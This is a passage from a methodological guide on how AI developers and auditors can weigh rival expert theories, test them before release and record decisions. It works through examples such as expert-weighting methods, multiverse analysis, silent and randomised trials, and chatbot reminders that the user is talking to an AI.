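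"Beat" here means a higher product of accuracy and information. Performance weighting made the combined distribution somewhat less accurate but much narrower. Average accuracy was 0.54 with equal weights and 0.43 with performance weights, when perfect calibration would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, had examined 33 of the same studies and found about twice as much information with performance weights, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide.

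A developer who needs a usable prior may welcome that trade, but it is worth less to an auditor.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due only to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times per study, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it was in 20. By their estimate, luck could still fully explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, and an auditor can't easily tell whether a given panel is one of them.

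### The case for equal weights

The first objection is that supporters of Cooke's method have relied on circular tests. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), an early comparison in which the method outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 cases measured success with the method's own formula, and used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. Holding back some seed questions for the evaluation fixes the reuse but doesn't change the measure of success.

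Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) partly answered the first in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*. They scored the 49 studies with five measures of accuracy, and performance weights did better on all but one, which rewards experts for being underconfident. However, they tested the weights on the same seeds used to set them. Cooke also co-wrote this study and the two that held back seeds, so the evidence still needs confirmation from people with no stake in the method.

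Another objection is that ten seeds provide little evidence about a person. In simulations from *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), even a test with 30 independent seeds missed about a third of the experts whose ranges were about a third too narrow. In 45 published studies, the number of seeds ranged from 7 to 21, with a median of 10.

Weights based on few seed questions can be unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 13 of the questions, the weights depended heavily on which three they left out. Seven experts received all the weight with some sets and none with others. The researchers concede that their tests validate the method, not any particular set of weights.

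Calleo found another problem with the formula, which assumes that the seeds are independent even though analysts often choose seeds that share a cause. In one study of political violence, 8 of the 21 seeds were counts of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region. If attacks rose worldwide that year for an unforeseen reason, an expert who gave sensible ranges could miss on all eight and look very unreliable. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seeds in each of three such studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depended on assumptions about how the seeds were related.

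In the political violence study, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 for accuracy, yet the classical model gave 98.2% of the weight to the least bad of them. Weights are relative, so an expert with a large weight may still be inaccurate. Hanea and Nane suggest that equal weights are a much better choice when the whole panel does badly.

Equal weights also do well when the auditor needs only a central estimate. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of a performance-weighted combination of their distributions, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of an equally weighted combination. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from combining whole distributions. Equal weights made the errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did (1.65/1.46 = 1.13), and the comparison favours performance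 weighting because it tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them.

The last objection is that seeds take too much work. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more, and advise analysts to write them with a couple of specialists, who then can't join the panel. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the work goes into writing clear questions, which every elicitation needs, and that finding an analyst who understands the statistics is harder. Equal weights need no seeds and, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes, they avoid the uncertainty of assigning weights. The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised this uncertainty as an objection. In his reply to them, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke complains that their evaluation didn't use the extensive public data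 on experts' performance.

A test in ecology partly supported each of the two camps. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the classical model to 13 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve a panel's estimates, but that nobody can be sure of this in advance. They saw seed questions as useful mainly for showing which combination of judgments best represents the uncertainty, even if that is the equally weighted one.

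The benefit of weighting depends largely on how different the experts are. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used a related scoring method to weight language models on a difficult multiple-choice test. With three similar models, weighting raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best of the seven scored 88.0% alone, so weighting mostly recovered the accuracy lost by including the weak models.

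For a disputed number, an auditor can reasonably calculate both equal and performance weights, leave out the cut-off, and publish both results beside the individual estimates. When Calleo tested simulated panels on new questions, performance weights without a cut-off had errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights, while weights with an optimised cut-off gained little or nothing. In theory, a cut-off serves to give experts no reason to misstate their beliefs. But it often leaves only one or two experts with any weight, and in an audit the people it removes may be the only members of their school.

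### From numbers to theories

An auditor can score experts only on numerical estimates, such as the 5th percentile of a quantity, and a theory has no percentiles to estimate. To use those scores to weight experts' views on a theory, the auditor has to assume that experts who estimate quantities well are also right about the theory.

This is most plausible when the seed questions resemble the dispute. Hanea and Nane prefer seeds from the same field as the real question, and predictions over facts about the past. If clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, a good seed would ask how many of the next 1,000 users who see a crisis line's number will tap on it. The company will know the answer in weeks. A poor seed would ask how many adults took antidepressants last year, since someone could know that without knowing how a lonely person reacts to a chatbot.

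Even good seed questions may not show how much weight an expert's theory deserves. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another, which is often what theories are about.

A whole school of experts can also share an error that none of the seed questions test. Before the trial that overturned the use of encainide and flecainide after heart attacks, cardiologists could have answered seed questions about how often the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. Those who prescribed the drugs most would probably have scored best, and performance weighting would have given the most influence to the people most committed to the false theory. Calleo reaches a related conclusion mathematically. If all the seeds deviate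 from expectations in the same direction, the experts' answers cannot show whether the experts share a bias or the seeds deviated together by chance. Distinguishing the two requires outside information, such as how the same quantities behaved in earlier years.

Weighting every expert equally still leaves the result dependent on the auditor's choices, because a school of thought gains influence when the auditor invites more of its members. If each school gets an equal share instead, the result depends on how the auditor divides the experts into schools.

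On some questions, nobody's judgment deserves much weight. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the engineer Granger Morgan distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which they do not. In a related talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warned against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the research.

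### Four ways to treat rival theories

| Treatment | When it fits | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool the experts' estimates | They agree on how something works and differ about a number | The result may be one that no theory predicts |
| Weight the theories by predictive success | Each theory has made forecasts that somebody can check | The true theory may be missing from the list |
| Keep the theories as separate branches | They imply different decisions, and the evidence cannot yet choose between them | Someone still has to decide |
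| Refuse to weight | The dispute is about values | People may present a factual dispute as one about values to avoid a test |

Pooling suits a disputed response rate, but with rival mechanisms it has the same fault as averaging clinicians' ratings.

The second treatment scores the theories instead of the people. Rongen and colleagues mention a study that treated Covid-19 forecasting models as the experts in a classical model and compared their forecasts with what happened. Statisticians more often use Bayesian model averaging, which multiplies each theory's starting weight by the probability of the observed result under that theory.

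Suppose 20% of a chatbot's distressed users seek help if it doesn't remind them that it is an AI. One theory predicts that reminders will raise this to 24%, and another that they will lower it to 14%. In a pilot with 100 users who get reminders, 22 seek help. This result is about nine times as probable under the first theory as under the second, so an auditor who began with equal weights should give the first theory a weight of 90%.

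But a third theory holds that reminders have no effect, so 20% will still seek help. It predicted the result almost as well as the first. If the auditor starts with equal weights on all three, they end up with 48% on the theory that reminders help, 47% on the theory that they have no effect and 5% on the theory that they do harm. The pilot was good evidence against the theory that reminders do harm, but the first theory got 90% only because the third was left out. The weights always add up to 100%, even if every theory on the list is false.

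The third treatment is to work out the consequences of each theory separately. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests doing this when experts' judgments differ widely, because the differences may reflect different schools of thought. Course slides from the University of Bristol (2013) give a more general reason, that enforced agreement cannot be a valid scientific goal.

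If every branch leads to the same decision, the auditor needs no weights. If the branches lead to different decisions, the auditor can calculate the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose that reminders lead 40 more people in every 1,000 to seek help under one theory and 60 fewer under the other. If w is the probability of the first theory, the gains and losses balance when

40w = 60(1 − w), so w = 0.6

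If help-seeking is all that matters, the developer should therefore use reminders only when the first theory is more than 60% likely to be right. Specialists who could never agree on an exact probability may well agree that it is below 60%. A logic tree also keeps the branches visible, but its weighted average requires a weight for every branch. The break-even calculation shows how precise those weights have to be.

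None of these methods can settle a dispute over values. Suppose every clinician on the panel expects that, for every 1,000 people, reminders will prevent 50 cases of heavy use but stop 20 people from seeking help. Whether to use reminders then depends on whether preventing 2.5 cases of heavy use is worth one person not seeking help. No seed question can show who is right about that, and weighting the clinicians by accuracy would give the best forecasters more influence over a moral question. The auditor should report the 2.5-to-1 ratio and leave the choice to whoever is accountable to users for it.

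## Testing rival theories before release

Weights on experts and theories only summarise opinion. Developers can also measure how much a disputed theory changes what their system does, and sometimes find out whether the theory is true. The easiest test needs only some computer time, while the hardest takes years. An auditor should start with the easiest and stop when no likely result of the next test would change a decision.

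### Rebuilding the system under the rival theory

The auditor replaces one assumption with its rival, retrains the system with everything else unchanged, and runs both versions on the same people. The *decision change rate* is the share of decisions that differ.

Suppose a programme has places for 300 of 10,000 people. Models trained on two rival labels each select 300, and 180 people are on both lists. The other 120 places change hands, so the decision change rate is

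120 / 300 = 40%

The auditor then retrains the first model with the same label and a new random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. This time the lists share 285 people, and only 15, or 5%, differ.

The auditor needs this baseline because training involves chance. According to *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), the seed affects a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training examples, so two runs with identical settings can produce substantially different models. Here the label clearly matters, because changing it moved 40% of the places, while a new seed moved only 5%. If a new seed had moved 35%, the label would have mattered little, and the bigger problem would have been that the programme was choosing people almost arbitrarily.

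The rate also depends on what the auditor counts. In the example, 120 people lose a place and 120 gain one, so 2.4% of the 10,000 people get a different decision. Most of the 10,000 were never near the cut-off, so the share of places that go to different people is more informative when places are scarce. Two completely unrelated labels would have about nine selected people in common by chance, so 97% of places would go to different people.

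Two versions can be similarly accurate and still disagree about many cases, so comparing their accuracy can't replace comparing their predictions. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) retrained classifiers on random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine data sets, pairs of these models differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed about 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. Resampling the data is a stricter baseline than changing the seed, and it suits a system that its developers will keep retraining on new records. The study trained ten models on each data set and compared all 45 pairs. An auditor could train ten models per label and compare the disagreement in the 100 pairs across labels with that in the 45 pairs within each label. If the baseline disagreement is high, averaging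 several resampled models can lower it. In the study, averaging five models cut disagreement by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy, but required five times the computation.

Chance can even reverse a result. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three runs of a method for improving a language model through majority votes. On the same 175 problems, one run gained 20 correct answers and lost 11, while another gained 19 and lost 29. A developer who had tried only one random seed could have concluded either that the method helped or that it hurt.

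Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, made a related comparison on a synthetic version of the patient data behind the spending label. They first kept one label and found that they could reverse between 1% and just over 2% of selection decisions, depending on the label, by switching to a model that fitted almost as well. When they allowed any weighted mix of three labels, the share rose to nearly 5%. The choice of label therefore mattered more than the choice among good models. These are worst-case figures for linear models, since a decision counts if any permitted model reverses it.

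They also found that when the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half the places went to the same people under every mix. A hospital can offer those patients a place without settling which label is right.

When the two labels select different people, it matters where in the ranking they disagree, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out. If everyone who gains or loses a place ranks between about 150th and 450th under both labels, the theories disagree only about borderline cases, but if someone ranks tenth under one label and 5,000th under the other, the theories disagree about who needs help at all.

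### Changing many assumptions at once

Developers who change one assumption at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. A model that uses both past spending and insurance type may barely change when they drop either one, because the other carries much of the same information, but it may change a lot when they drop both.

*Multiverse analysis* runs every defensible combination of choices. With two labels, three sets of inputs, two priors and two ways of filling in missing values, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, and training each with ten seeds takes 240 runs. That takes little compute for a small model of patient records but is infeasible for a large language model, so the auditor has to choose a few versions or rescore existing replies under rival rubrics.

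The analysis should also cover choices that nobody thinks of as theories, such as how to fill in missing values. In *Data as a Lever* (2025), changing only that method raised the share of people with conflicting predictions from 14% to 24%. However, *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that testing many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, so the auditor should include only rivals that a qualified specialist would defend. The assumption register already lists these.

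To find out which choices matter most, researchers often fit a regression that predicts each version's result from the choices behind it. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) argues that the usual regression misses combinations like the one above because it assumes each choice has a separate effect that adds to the others. With 24 versions, an auditor can read the whole table instead.

The versions may also fail on different cases. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran a study that had classified political texts. The choice of algorithm produced most of the variation, and the effects mostly kept their original direction. But in some versions, one language model failed to classify more than half of the texts, and the failure rate differed across parties. The auditor should report how many cases each version left unanswered, because the answered cases may not be typical.

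### When many teams analyse the same data

A multiverse analysis includes only the alternatives its designers thought of. Giving the same data to independent teams shows what other qualified people would have done.

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of this kind in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the original data for each claim to at least five analysts. A total of 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

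| Comparison with the original study | Share of reanalyses |
| --- | --- |
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 57% |
| Same conclusion | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite conclusion | 2% |

Analysts usually agreed on the direction of an effect but not on its size, which is worrying for developers, who often need the size to set a cut-off or a prior. Every analyst reached the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Agreement with the original conclusion was no more common among analysts who rated themselves as more expert, or for claims based on larger samples. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, which developers mostly train on. The analysts had seen the published studies, which may have led them to make choices closer to the original ones, although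 some may have wanted to find something different.

It is less clear why teams differ. In an earlier project, 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Their 1,253 models produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams who favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects, and that five design choices explained about two thirds of the gap between these teams and those who opposed it. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the result to a coding error that had in effect removed 80 estimates from four teams. When they corrected the error, the link with ideology was no longer statistically significant.

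The evidence therefore firmly establishes that answers vary widely, but not that politics is the reason. Whether or not it is, an auditor should ask a supporter of the rival theory to specify the rival version of the system, because developers who think a theory is wrong may unintentionally build a poor version of it.

### Checking against an outcome the theory did not supply

A high decision change rate shows that a theory affects decisions, but not whether the theory is right. To test that, the auditor needs an outcome that does not come from the theory, such as the blood tests used to check the spending label.

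The auditor can also check whether the system predicts something it shouldn't. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. She measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen person without it.

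| Outcome | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| First-year grades above the median | 0.63 |
| Grades at graduation | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Being white | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The model had no information about race, but it separated white from non-white students much better than it separated strong from weak ones. A law school that looked at just the first row would have seen only a mediocre model of academic success.

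Coston turns this comparison into a formal test. The test rescales the model's scores for each outcome, measures the prediction error for every student, and checks whether the unwanted outcome is reliably harder to predict than the wanted ones. The model passed for gender and failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. After rescaling, a useless model that gave everyone the same score would predict "white" with 93% confidence, and would also seem to predict race best for about nine in ten students. The AUC is better evidence for the conclusion because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. Coston also stresses that failing the test is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small, and that passing it rules out only one kind of error.

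Auditors often have to check a theory against several imperfect measures because no single outcome is available. *Construct Validity* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research, proposes a way to compare such measures that builds on Cronbach and Meehl's network of predictions. The researcher lists candidate measures of a construct, then sets numerical restrictions that a good measure should meet. These are a minimum correlation with related things, a maximum correlation with unrelated things, and a minimum difference between groups known to differ. The measures that meet every restriction form the *admissible set*. A measure's *construct validity profile* shows the margin by which it meets each restriction, with a negative number for a violation.

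The invented example below concerns the theory that people who forget a chatbot is an AI come to rely on it too much. The number in brackets is the margin.

| Measure of over-reliance | Correlation with relatives' reports of neglected duties (at least 0.30) | Correlation with using the chatbot for paid work (at most 0.15) | Gap between people who have tried to quit and others (at least 0.50 standard deviations) | Admissible? |
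| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes of use per day | 0.33 (+0.03) | 0.41 (−0.26) | 0.62 (+0.12) | No |
| Use after midnight | 0.36 (+0.06) | 0.09 (+0.06) | 0.55 (+0.05) | Yes |
| Questionnaire score | 0.48 (+0.18) | 0.05 (+0.10) | 0.90 (+0.40) | Yes |

Minutes of use is inadmissible because it partly measures how much people work. The auditor then estimates the effect of reminders with each admissible measure. If reminders reduce late-night use by 0.02 standard deviations and questionnaire scores by 0.15, the auditor should report the effect as a range from 0.02 to 0.15, which does not yet include sampling error. The profile also shows that this range is fragile, since raising the first threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 would exclude late-night use and leave only the larger effect.

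The result depends on the researcher's choice of measures and thresholds, and both need a justification. Specialists from rival schools could set the thresholds before anyone sees the data. The measures used as checks may be invalid too, and Dell and Rambachan concede that "validation cannot recurse forever". They recommend using a few restrictions based on well-accepted measures rather than many doubtful ones.

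### A test that both sides accept

Supporters of a theory can usually explain away someone else's test. In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment for which their theories predict different results. The best-known recent case, the Cogitate study, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Integrated information theory defines consciousness as a network's ability to influence itself and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain.

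Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Proponents of both theories and neutral researchers together chose three predictions, defined what would count as passing or failing, and registered all of this before the final analysis. The neutral researchers were responsible for collecting and analysing the data. This separation was not quite complete, since ARC-COGITATE, the consortium's website, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a lead investigator at a site that recorded patients' brain activity.

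The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 of them, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. For the first two methods, they refined their analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

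| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which areas carry what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must | The back carries most, and the front adds nothing | The front carried the category, but not the identity and hardly the orientation |
| What happens while a picture is visible? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back throughout | The back stayed active, but not for orientation; the front generally had no second burst |
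| Which areas synchronise? | The front with areas that recognise categories | Areas at the back, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither; an exploratory one partly fitted workspace theory |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the same method detected strong responses at the front of the brain when the pictures appeared. Integrated information theory's main failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back. Its supporters replied that there were too few electrodes in the right place, and the study had only 12 in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also said the results as a whole supported their theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that workspace theorists published their own interpretation of the data. The consortium declined to name a winner.

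In 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* explains one objection to the theory, which is that it implies that even an inactive grid of computer circuits is slightly conscious. Even some critics of the theory thought the letter badly reasoned, according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, March 2025) argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) examined the pseudoscience charge critically and looked for lessons for the field.

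The experiment could not have settled this dispute, because it tested where and when the theories expect brain activity, not their mathematical or computational core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that proponents can revise the biological claims and keep the core. They also had no agreed formula for combining results across predictions and methods. Both theories could also be wrong, and there are many others. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions one count of 22 biological theories of consciousness and a broader count of more than 200.

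Even so, Cogitate required each side to name results that would count against its own theory, and some of those results then appeared. Separate studies had not achieved this. The rivals also kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further planned test in monkeys and mice, with proponents among the researchers.

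Seven years passed between the first Cogitate meeting and publication. A developer can move faster because the question is narrower. It can decide whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI without settling which theory of human attachment is true. Both sides need to agree in writing on the outcome to measure, the size of effect that would change the design, and what the developer will do if neither theory fits. They should also agree on which technical faults would void the test. If the Cogitate consortium had set a minimum number of electrodes for each brain area, either the losing side could not have used too few electrodes as an excuse afterwards, or everyone would have known in advance that the test was too weak.

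### Running the system silently

In a *silent trial*, the system makes predictions about new cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases don't see the predictions. The system's mistakes therefore affect nobody, and an auditor can run two rival versions on the same cases.

Gabriele Campanella and colleagues reported a silent trial in Nature Medicine in 2025. Their model looks at stained slides of lung tumours and predicts whether the tumour has a mutation in a gene called EGFR, on the theory that the mutation leaves visible traces in the tissue. The researchers checked its predictions against genetic sequencing, an independent test for the mutation. The model's AUC was 0.85 on slides from the hospital where the team developed it and 0.89 in the silent trial. The researchers estimated that using the model could avoid up to 43% of rapid genetic tests.

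Silent trials can also expose failures that earlier tests missed. At a children's hospital in Toronto, Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran a silent trial of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

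Developers should score a silent trial against the independent outcome from the previous test, not against the doubtful label. Even then, the trial can't show how people respond to a system. It is nearly useless for a chatbot, because what a user says next depends on the chatbot's reply, so the developer can compare only the first reply each version would have given.

### Randomised trials

To learn whether a system helps, developers have to let it affect decisions for a randomly chosen group. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women in breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system rated each scan's risk, and usually only the high-risk scans went to two radiologists.

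Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group, about 29% more than the 262 in the control group, which was nearly the same size. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. But detection is a surrogate outcome, and the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggest that a scan missed something. In the final results, published in the Lancet in 2026, the AI group had 82 of these cancers and the control group had 93. That was enough to conclude that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the AI group's lower count could have been due to chance.

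A trial like this compares a whole system with current practice, so it can't show which of the system's theories are responsible for any improvement. To test one theory, the developer has to randomise between two versions that differ only in that theory. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that comes close to this. It randomised which of two equally accurate models supplied the scores a reviewer saw, to find out whether the choice of model affected applicants' outcomes. The same design would work for two models trained on rival labels, and would show whether a high decision change rate in the software still affects final decisions after human review.

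The trial must also be large enough to detect the effect that either theory predicts. In the chatbot reminder example, one theory predicts that the share of distressed users who seek help will rise from 20% to 24%, and the other predicts that it will fall to 14%. With 1,000 people in each group and the usual 5% standard for significance, the trial would detect the drop about 95% of the time but the rise only about 58% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be strong evidence against the predicted drop but very little against the predicted rise. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the company needs about 1,700 people per group.

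### What tests before release cannot show

Some outcomes take years to measure. The MASAI trial needed two years of follow-up after each screening to count the cancers that appeared between screenings, and even that doesn't show whether fewer women will die. The trial that overturned the advice on peanuts had to follow infants until they were five. Few developers will delay a product that long, and they would probably have replaced the model by the time the results arrived. They have to rely on an early outcome instead, and the assumption that it predicts the later one is another expert theory that belongs in the register.

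Comparing rival theories cannot reveal an error they all share. If all the candidate labels come from clinic records, none of them covers people who never reach a clinic, and a multiverse analysis of a thousand versions will give the same wrong answer in every one. AI makes this worse by making extra measures easy to produce. In a companion lecture, *Measurement in the Age of AI*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn that measures from different AI models may share errors, as the models' priors did. They distinguish sensitivity analysis, which tests whether conclusions change between procedures, from validation, which compares a procedure with an explicit standard. Consistent results across procedures do not replace validation.

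**Systems that alter the evidence against them.** In their lecture on construct validity, Dell and Rambachan point out that a measure that is valid when researchers only use it to describe people may stop being valid once decisions depend on it, because people change their behaviour. For example, applicants who learn that a hiring tool rewards certain words will add them to their CVs.

A system can also produce records that confirm its own theory. Suppose 5% of people in each of two districts have a disease, but a tool wrongly rates district A as riskier. Clinics then test 80% of the people in A and 20% of those in B. The new records show the disease in 4% of A's residents and 1% of B's. A model retrained on these records will rate A as four times as risky, and will score well on the following year's records. Evaluating the tool on data from before its release would not reveal this feedback,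 because the tool had not yet influenced who got tested.

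## Deciding, recording and revising

When tests leave a theory unresolved, the developer still has to decide what to release, if anything, and has five options.

| Option | When it fits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the dependence | The system does its job about as well without the theory | Leave past spending out of a model that looks for sick patients |
| Let the user choose | The answer depends on the user's own values, and the user bears the consequences | A setting for how often a chatbot mentions that it is an AI |
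| Pick a design that does tolerably under every rival | Each theory's favourite design does badly if another theory is true, and a compromise does not | One reminder instead of constant reminders or none |
| Narrow the use | Good tests support the theory, but only for some people or tasks | Offer a tool only for the age group in the trial |
| Don't release | Mistakes would be serious and hard to notice or undo, and people have a reasonable alternative | Scoring job applicants' feelings from their faces, which the EU already bans |

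Removing the system's dependence on the contested theory is usually the best option when possible, because the developer no longer needs to know which experts are right. Letting the user choose a theory works only if the user is the person affected. An employer who picks a theory of personality is choosing for the applicants, who never see the options. A person in distress is the one affected, but is still badly placed to choose between schools of therapy.

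Developers who narrow a system's use have to enforce the limit in the software, since an instruction in the manual won't stop a busy clinic from using the tool on everyone. Withholding a system also has drawbacks, because the people who would have used it will continue their current practice, which may depend on the same theory or a worse one. The auditor should therefore compare the system with that practice rather than with a perfect system.

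### Deciding without agreed probabilities

The chatbot's developer could choose only between constant reminders and none, so it needed to know whether the theory that reminders prompt people to seek help was more than 60% likely. A third design can make that number matter less. For example, the chatbot could give one reminder and offer to help the user find a person to talk to.

| Design | Change if reminders prompt people to turn to others | Change if reminders drive people away | Largest regret |
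| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder in every conversation | +40 | −60 | 60 |
| Reminder only if asked | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| One reminder with an offer of help | +25 | −10 | 15 |

*Regret* is the gap between a design's result and the best result available under the same theory. If reminders prompt people to seek help, the single reminder gains 25 and the best design gains 40, so the single reminder has a regret of 15. A developer who wants to minimise the largest regret would choose the single reminder. One who wants the best worst case would give reminders only if asked, because that design never does harm. Choosing between these rules is a value judgment about whether causing harm is worse than missing a chance to help.

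For a developer who cares only about the expected number of people who seek help, the single reminder is the best design if that theory's probability is between 29% and 77%. *Converging Risks*, a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, applies similar reasoning to public policy and recommends measures that would work in a range of possible futures.

A single stated probability doesn't show how much an expert knows. Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees only one star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one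 of the three sides you saw has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility reflects your ignorance of the other three sides and closes once you have seen them.

Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for the claim and how strong it is against it, as well as how probable the claim is. The analyst writes the answers as three numbers that add up to 1, for certainty that the claim is true (C), certainty that it is false (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N).

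Suppose two clinicians each give a 55% probability that reminders prompt people to seek help.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Clinician 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

If the only choice were between constant reminders and none, the first clinician's answer of 55% would count against reminders, because it is below the 60% threshold. The second clinician's range includes the threshold, so it wouldn't settle that choice. But the whole range lies between 29% and 77%, where the single reminder does best.

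Lohn's brief is about AI catastrophe and gives no rule for choosing between designs. In one study that Lohn discusses, sceptics put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.001, and a more concerned group put it at 0.25. Both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. An auditor who sees two schools far apart should check for this before assuming that they interpret the supporting evidence differently.

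Combining several experts' answers is the method's weak point. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which clinicians who have read the same trials do not. Lohn suggests a form of averaging for such cases. He also acknowledges that experts may be less accurate with these numbers than with probabilities, which they have practised more. For most audits, it is worth asking the two extra questions without using the combination rules.

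### What the record must contain

The developer should record each decision in the assumption register, in enough detail that a stranger could tell when it is out of date. Here is an entry for the reminders.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim and rating | Users who forget that a chatbot is an AI come to rely on it too much; 3, disputed |
| Decision | One reminder with an offer of help |
| Rejected options | Constant reminders (could stop 60 in 1,000 from seeking help); reminders only if asked (gives up a likely benefit) |
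| Dissent | A crisis-line worker on the panel expects even one reminder to lose some callers; signed statement attached |
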